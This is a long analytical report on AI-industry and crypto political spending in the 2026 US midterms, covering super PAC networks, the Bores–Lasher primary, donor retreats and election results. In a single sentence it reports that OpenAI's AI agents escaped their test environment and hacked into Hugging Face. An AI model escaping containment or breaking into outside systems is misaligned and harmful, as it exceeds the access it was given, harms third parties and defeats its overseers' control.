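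Polls support Carson. Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, and AI ranked 29th, though its importance had risen more than that of any other issue. Rogelberg also reports a March NBC News poll in which 57 percent of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. An ad for lighter regulation would therefore have raised a minor issue on which most viewers probably disagreed with the sponsor. Public First mostly avoided the subject even though public opinion was on its side, which suggests that voters' lack of interest mattered at least as much as their dislike of AI.

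### Public First and Anthropic's gifts

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to support candidates who want to regulate AI, as CNN reported. Its structure resembles Leading the Future's. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans, and a nonprofit called Public First Action funds both. By November, the nonprofit had given $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values PAC, and $1 million to a third committee, Public First PAC, which passed most of its money to the other two.

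Public First wants AI companies to disclose more about their work and favors export controls on AI chips. It also opposes overriding state laws without a strong federal standard, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026). That puts it closer to Leading the Future than their opposing ads suggest. Carson told CNBC that if Congress passed comprehensive rules, preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order".

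Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. When it announced the second gift, Anthropic (2026) said both were for public education and policy work, and that the nonprofit could not use either to influence an election at any level of government. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to the super PAC side of the network.

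Public First Action could easily have kept to that restriction. It had raised more than $80 million by June 30, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and only $20 million of that came from Anthropic. The remaining $60 million more than covered the $24.3 million that the nonprofit gave its super PACs. But a large gift for public education frees other donors' money for campaigns, so the restriction limits Anthropic's influence on elections less than it might seem to. Outsiders also can't tell which donors paid for the ads. Carson has said only that the donors include employees of OpenAI, Google and other AI companies.

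AI money could also hurt the candidate it was supposed to help, even when it came from the side that wants more regulation. Public First spent $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, whose challenger, Nida Allam, attacked her for having the support of an AI-linked group. The morning after the primary, Foushee led by little more than 1,000 votes. By July, all but one of the candidates Public First had backed had won.

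### The race in New York's 12th District

The exception was Alex Bores, a 35-year-old member of the New York State Assembly. He had worked as a data scientist at Palantir and says he quit over its work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations. In October 2025, he entered the Democratic primary to succeed Representative Jerry Nadler, who was retiring. The district, in central Manhattan, is so Democratic that the primary would very likely decide who held the seat, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026).

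Bores had led the effort to pass the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education), New York's law on AI safety plans and incident reports. Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded legislators to weaken the reporting requirements and reduce the penalties in his version, which brought the act closer to California's. Leading the Future supports the final law, but CNBC reports that it opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a stricter one.

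Bores's support for the RAISE Act does not fully explain why the network targeted him, because Leading the Future did not target Micah Lasher, another Assembly member in the same primary who had co-sponsored the bill. Unlike Lasher, Bores had led the campaign for the law and made AI safety central to his candidacy. Molly White told WYSU that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI legislation, and that the real aim of such spending was to send a message to other candidates. *The Influence Machine* cites an argument, made on the online forum LessWrong, that the group wanted to "make an example" of Bores whether or not he lost.

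In one early ad about AI policy, Think Big warned that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". Think Big also attacked Bores over immigration, with a narrator saying, "It's black and white: Alex Bores' tech company works for ICE." This was misleading because Bores had left the company, Palantir, years before the ad ran, by his own account in protest. The attack was also odd because Think Big's network had taken money from Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. Presumably Think Big expected Manhattan Democrats to care more about deportations than about differences between state laws.

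Jobs and Democracy PAC replied in similar terms: "Right-wing billionaires think they can buy this congressional seat". Leading the Future also portrayed Bores as a tool of OpenAI's main competitor, and his rivals repeated the claim, Newsday reported. At a debate, Jack Schlossberg, a rival candidate and member of the Kennedy family, told Bores that he was in the middle of "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic".

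Lasher won on June 23 with 39.1 percent of the vote to Bores's 35 percent, according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*, which summarizes a report by The Verge. The Information put the margin at about 5,000 votes. Schlossberg finished a distant third.

Published totals for the spending range from about $21 million to nearly $30 million.

| Source | Date | What it counts | Amount |
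|---|---|---|---|
| AInauten, from The Verge | June 2026 | Pro-Bores groups | $19.26 million |
| AInauten, from The Verge | June 2026 | Leading the Future against Bores | $8.15 million |
| The Information | June 2026 | All AI-affiliated groups | nearly $30 million |
| WYSU | July 14, 2026 | Groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic | more than $23 million |
| WYSU | July 14, 2026 | All AI and technology groups | more than $29 million |
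| Sledge | October 29, 2026 | Leading the Future and Public First networks | $21.3 million |
| Citation Needed | After mid-October 2026 | Think Big against Bores | $8.2 million |

The sources give similar figures for Think Big's spending against Bores and differ mainly in which of his supporters they count. Subtracting Think Big's share from Sledge's figure leaves about $13 million for Public First. Other groups spent several million more, including $3.3 million from a super PAC that the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen launched.

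Much of the press called the race a proxy war between OpenAI and Anthropic, an imprecise description of both sides. Anthropic had barred the use of its gifts in elections, and Larsen's money had nothing to do with the company. On the other side, OpenAI's president was a major donor, but the description leaves out Andreessen and Horowitz, who gave more.

### Competing explanations of the result

Bores may have lost because of Think Big's advertising. If about 2,500 of Lasher's voters had chosen Bores instead, the two would have tied, and $8 million of attack ads could plausibly have changed that many votes. But Bores's supporters spent more than twice as much as Think Big. Lasher was also the favorite, and he was helped by $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, the former New York mayor he had once worked for.

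Leading the Future did not claim credit for Bores's defeat. Fairshake had boasted of ending Katie Porter's career, though it had a much weaker case for claiming credit. Asked about Bores's loss, Josh Vlasto said only that Leading the Future would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails", according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*.

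Bores's allies believe the attack nearly elected him. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash carried him to within a few thousand votes of a seat. Nguyen had already argued in May, in The Verge article *AI tried to bury this politician*, that the attack was making Bores better known.

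Bores rose in the polls, but the attack was only one possible cause. Leading the Future got involved early, when a little-known state legislator in a crowded field would have polled badly anyway. His supporters then spent about $19 million on advertising in a single district. Some of that money came in because of the attack, so the backlash contributed to his rise. But that much favorable advertising would probably have helped him whatever had prompted it, and comparing polls from before and after can't separate the effect of the backlash from that of the advertising.

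The case that the fight drew attention to AI regulation is somewhat stronger. Bores told The Intercept he thought the money had made AI a more prominent issue, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the interview. Public First Action raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, and its organizers credited anger at the industry's super PACs. Bores and the organizers both had reasons to say so, but the donations were real. The effect on voters is harder to see because concern about AI was rising for other reasons, including data centers and jobs. In July, Axios judged in *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

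The choice between Bores and Lasher mattered very little for AI policy, even if Think Big's $8.2 million decided the race, because both candidates support AI regulation. Lasher supports the RAISE Act and a moratorium on building data centers. In his victory speech, he told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them.

The spending therefore makes sense mainly as a warning to other politicians, and there is some evidence that the warning worked. *The Influence Machine* cites AI policy contacts in Washington who said members of Congress were being advised not to take pro-safety positions. These accounts are secondhand and anonymous, though they fit a comment by Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center, who told The Texas Tribune that politicians who see an industry spend heavily may be afraid of angering it.

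Some legislators were not afraid, including those in Illinois who passed SB 315. In Utah, the White House had pressed the Republican state legislator Doug Fiefia to drop a bill on AI transparency. He campaigned openly against AI super PAC money, won his June primary for the state Senate and promised to keep working on the issue. Carson told CNBC in July that he was seeing more AI bills in Congress, which the outlet linked to worries about powerful new models. But a warning would mainly affect legislators less committed than Fiefia, and if one of them decided not to write a bill, there would be no public record of that decision.

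## The November 2026 election and the donors' retreat

Leading the Future went into the general election without $25 million it had expected. The group had said Greg and Anna Brockman would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. In February it told the New York Times that the second half would arrive by the end of March. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, reports that the money never came.

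### Brockman and OpenAI's staff

OpenAI had already decided not to give money itself. Chris Lehane explained the decision in a memo to staff in February, the week Anthropic announced its first gift to Public First. He wrote that the company would not fund political committees or advocacy nonprofits because it wanted to keep control of its political spending, according to Gold's *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*. Employees still questioned Lehane about Leading the Future at a meeting in May, and some criticized Brockman's gift as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation.

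OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published on June 1, said that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI", that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that the company neither directed Leading the Future nor had visibility into its operations. The statement did not mention Lehane's part in starting the group, but said that employees who advise political organizations speak only for themselves. It also criticized astroturfing, or disguising an organized campaign as a grassroots one. The same month, Leading the Future's nonprofit admitted that its vendor had fake accounts on X.

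About ten days later, Brockman wrote to staff on Slack that he felt "terrible about the fact that LTF keeps reflecting on the company" and had "no plans to donate more at this time". *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) quotes another part of the message, in which he said he had been thinking about "how to turn the ship on it", so he may have hoped to change the group before giving up on it. He never announced the decision, but The New York Times reported it on September 30.

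*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) credits the staff with changing Brockman's position, and his statements support that. But the payment was already two months late when OpenAI published its statement, and Brockman had said in a May interview that he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions. His doubts may have begun before the staff pressure peaked.

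The $140 million that Leading the Future announced in April probably included the Brockmans' unpaid pledge of a second gift. If so, the network had at most about $115 million.

### The Guardrails Alliance and the other donors

Stan reports that in July some OpenAI staff promised more than $200,000 in total to the Guardrails Alliance, a new super PAC founded by Democratic organizers. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to AI politics from the Higher Ground Institute, says the alliance also has support from teachers' unions. The alliance wants stronger AI regulation, but unlike Public First, it mainly attacks candidates backed by the AI industry. Its stated goal is to make "AI money politically toxic".

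At the end of June, the alliance had nearly $400,000, while Leading the Future's main committee had $31.5 million. By mid-October, the alliance had announced another $1.65 million and spent $1.2 million against candidates whom Leading the Future supported. OpenAI's employees probably hurt the network more through Brockman than through the alliance, since the gift he withheld was more than a hundred times what they pooled.

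Other donors were also losing interest. Leading the Future reported no new donations from July through September, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). In October, Jay Carney, who works for Ron Conway, said that Conway regretted giving to the group. Conway had fallen out with Fairshake in much the same way two years earlier. Also in October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

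There is no public sign that Andreessen or Horowitz has broken with the group. But Citation Needed lists no gifts from them after those of February 11, 2026, so they did not make up for the money Brockman withheld.

A later gift from the founders could still appear in Leading the Future's post-election report, which was due by December 3 and covers October 15 to November 23. Building the Future, the network's data center committee, reported no donations through September 30 and then spent $2.5 million in the last weeks of the campaign, so either Leading the Future or a new donor paid for that spending.

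### Why so little went to competitive races

In July the network's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told Axios that its resources would let it keep "building a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". By October 26, it had spent $7.4 million on general-election races and reported $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of figures from The Intercept. Its general-election spending finished at about $10 million, most of it in safe seats.

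Using independent race ratings, Sledge found in late October that Leading the Future and Public First together had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. A late burst of advertising in South Carolina raised Leading the Future's share. Still, the three competitive races named in post-election tallies account for about $6.3 million of the $37.6 million the network spent on the whole cycle, and some of that $6.3 million went to primaries.

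One explanation is that the public had turned against the industry. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that AI companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout" and systems that threaten people's jobs. Support from Leading the Future had become a risk for candidates. In September, more than 100 Democratic campaign staffers signed an open letter urging party leaders to refuse its money. Yildirim adds that some Republican candidates were breaking with Trump to call for stricter rules on AI.

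Hashim and Irwin blame the network's own judgment. They say that it courted donors from both parties and then alienated some of them with partisan moves, and that it failed to foresee how AI accidents would change the debate. In July, OpenAI admitted that its AI agents had escaped their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Transformer, which published their analysis, isn't a detached observer, since its reporting helped stir up OpenAI's staff.

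But the network might have favored safe seats anyway. Fairshake favored them in 2024, before data centers were a national issue. Leading the Future also spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. That spending is much easier to explain as an investment in someone who was going to be in Congress regardless than as a choice based on AI policy.

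A group of this size can also achieve much more by spending in primaries than in close general elections. Outside groups spent $3.2 billion on the general-election contests that had a declared winner by mid-November, according to PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026). Leading the Future's $10 million would be about 0.3 percent of that.

Public anger helps explain why a network that had promised to keep expanding its list of allies left more than $20 million unspent, but it probably isn't the only reason for the caution.

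### Three losses and a disputed sum

According to Gage, Leading the Future "lost every competitive general-election race it entered". She lists three Republicans: Darline Graham, who ran for the Senate in South Carolina; Aaron Flint, who ran in Montana's 1st District; and Laurie Buckhout, whom the network had supported since North Carolina's March primary.

Two races make the network's record slightly better than that. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) lists money from the network for Buckhout only in her primary, which she won, and therefore counts her race as a mixed result. The Guardrails Alliance then spent $612,000 against her, and she lost to the incumbent Democrat, Don Davis. Gage also mentions a win by Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat, separately from the network's wins in safe seats. Public First had supported his Republican opponent, Scott Singer.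 If that race counts as competitive, Leading the Future won one of its four competitive races.

The network spent far more on Graham than on any other candidate that autumn. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Published figures for the network's spending on Graham differ by $2 million.

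| Source | Date of the figure | What it counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gage, from Transformer's tracker | November 6 | Spending reported to the FEC | $3.2 million |
| White | November 4 | AI money in the primary runoff and the general election | $4.1 million |
| Stan | November 5 | Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future | $4.8 million |
| Citation Needed | Undated | American Mission and Building the Future | $5.2 million |

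White runs the Citation Needed tracker, so her two figures probably differ because reports from the last days of the campaign arrived after she wrote. The lowest figure is the latest of the three dated ones, so timing cannot explain it. Transformer's tracker was probably missing some reports, because on November 6 it showed $27.9 million for all the super PACs on the industry's side, less than the $28.4 million that Hashim and Irwin had reported for Leading the Future alone three weeks before. The $5.2 million figure is the best of the four because it is the most complete and comes with the names of both committees that paid.

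### Fairshake's 92 percent

Fairshake, which Andreessen Horowitz also financed for 2026, spent about four times as much as Leading the Future and reported a far better record. Its spokesman told the newsletter Crypto In America that the network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. White separated the races by how uncertain they were and got very different results.

| Measure of Fairshake's record in 2026 | Result | Rate |
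|---|---|---|
| All races, by the spokesman's count | 86 of 93 | 92% |
| Races where its candidate was a clear or likely favorite | 74 of 74 | 100% |
| Competitive races, primaries included | 10 of 18 | 56% |
| Competitive general-election races | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| Share of its $154.5 million that backed winners | about half | about 50% |

(White's two groups add up to 84 wins in 92 races, slightly fewer than the spokesman's count. The difference is too small to matter.)

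A win rate counts every race equally, so a small advertisement for an incumbent in a safe seat counts as much as the most expensive Senate campaign in the country. A group can raise its rate by adding races it can't lose. Four-fifths of Fairshake's races were of this kind, and winning them shows only that it could identify likely winners, as anyone with access to a forecast can.

The most expensive loss was in Ohio. Fairshake had claimed credit for Sherrod Brown's defeat in 2024, and the same year Brian Armstrong, the head of Coinbase, boasted that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". Brown then ran in the special election for the Senate seat that JD Vance had left, and won, although crypto groups spent more than $64 million opposing him and supporting the Republican, Jon Husted. That is the most the industry has ever spent on one race.

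Fairshake also lost Representative Bryan Steil of Wisconsin, who chaired the House subcommittee on digital assets. Its only win in a competitive general election was in Nebraska, where it spent $13.5 million against the independent Dan Osborn. Osborn had spoken well of crypto, but his opponent, Senator Pete Ricketts, sits on the Banking Committee.

Crypto money did better in primaries. The industry's super PACs spent $48.5 million on competitive primaries and runoffs, including $30.8 million backing winners. But they spent $10.3 million unsuccessfully opposing Juliana Stratton in the Illinois Senate primary.

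White concludes that Fairshake has lost much of its power to frighten legislators, but that may be too strong. Brown is unusually well known in Ohio. A first-term member from a marginal district would still not want to face even a tenth of the spending he faced, though Fairshake can no longer tell that member that opposing crypto ends careers.

### A strong Democratic year

Most of the AI- or crypto-backed candidates who lost in November were Republicans, and almost any group that backed Republicans in close races did badly. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and took Senate seats from Republicans in Ohio, South Carolina, Iowa, Texas, Maine and Kansas. MAGA Inc. spent $471 million in what the New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump’s Super PAC Spent Nearly All Its Cash* (2026), called "landslide Republican losses".

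PaidForPolitics measures the share of each group's general-election money that went to the winning side. The share was 3 percent for the Senate Leadership Fund and 4 percent for the Congressional Leadership Fund, the two super PACs allied with Republican leaders in Congress. For their Democratic counterparts, it was 100 percent for WinSenate and 91 percent for House Majority PAC. It was 22 percent for Defend American Jobs, Fairshake's Republican arm. By this measure, Fairshake's year was typical for a Republican group, with results improved by Nebraska and some safe seats.

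Public First's results are another test of whether voters chose mainly on AI policy, because the group wants stricter AI rules and supported candidates of both parties. Its Democrats won, including Manny Rutinel in Colorado and Scott Wiener in California. Most of its Republicans lost, though Ricketts, whom it had supported in his primary, won. If voters had chosen mainly on AI policy, Public First's Republicans should have done better than Leading the Future's, but there is little sign that they did.

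The same caution applies to the results of groups that set out to punish the industry's allies. All five of the Guardrails Alliance's general-election targets lost, as did all six targets of Tomorrow Together, another new super PAC. Gage herself warns that most of these candidates were Republicans in a wave year. Only the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat on the alliance's list, plainly went against that pattern, and a single race is weak evidence.

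The national swing can also explain Andrews's win in South Carolina. A Democrat winning there is remarkable, but Democrats also won Senate seats in Texas and Kansas, where Leading the Future was not a major spender. The attack on "Data Center Darline" may have helped Andrews, but its effect can't be separated from that of the swing.

Votes on data centers are better evidence of anger at the industry. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, with nearly half of the measures in Ohio. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. These places are not typical, since a measure usually reaches the ballot where opponents have already organized, but the results are too lopsided for party loyalty to explain.

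In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. In an earlier survey, AI had ranked 29th among 39 issues. The two results are not directly comparable, because the exit poll also asked about data centers, and people readily agree that an issue matters when a pollster names it. Still, public concern had clearly grown, and Building the Future had entered the campaign in October on the unpopular side of the issue.

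### Plans for 2028 and the state of preemption

Leading the Future conceded little. It said it was committed to "a multi-cycle effort" and added that "2028 will show who actually cares". Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", although many of the Republicans it backed lost. Its co-founder Brad Carson said, "We showed our might". All the main groups intend to spend again.

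Leading the Future has more than $20 million, so it can start the next campaign without new donations. It would need more to match its 2026 spending, and with Brockman and Conway gone, Andreessen and Horowitz are the obvious people to ask. Hashim expects the network to return with a more partisan plan, which would end the bipartisan approach it copied from Fairshake. Its spending already favored Republicans, with half supporting them, 28 percent supporting Democrats, and the rest opposing Alex Bores.

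Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI rules by the election, so the network's main demand will probably go to the Congress that meets in January 2027, in which Democrats will control the House. Its new members should include Micah Lasher, who beat Bores and has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

The industry's position has also split. OpenAI supported the 2025 moratorium on state laws, but in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress in September for mandatory national safety requirements based on what AI systems can do. He wrote that OpenAI will keep supporting state legislation until Congress acts. The company also backs two bipartisan bills that would require independent audits of AI developers.

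Hashim and Irwin call preemption without an equivalent federal standard "untenable", and the new House makes that judgment hard to dispute. Even Carson has said he could accept preemption as part of a strict national law, but a Democratic House would probably ask for much more in return than the Republican Congress did in 2025.
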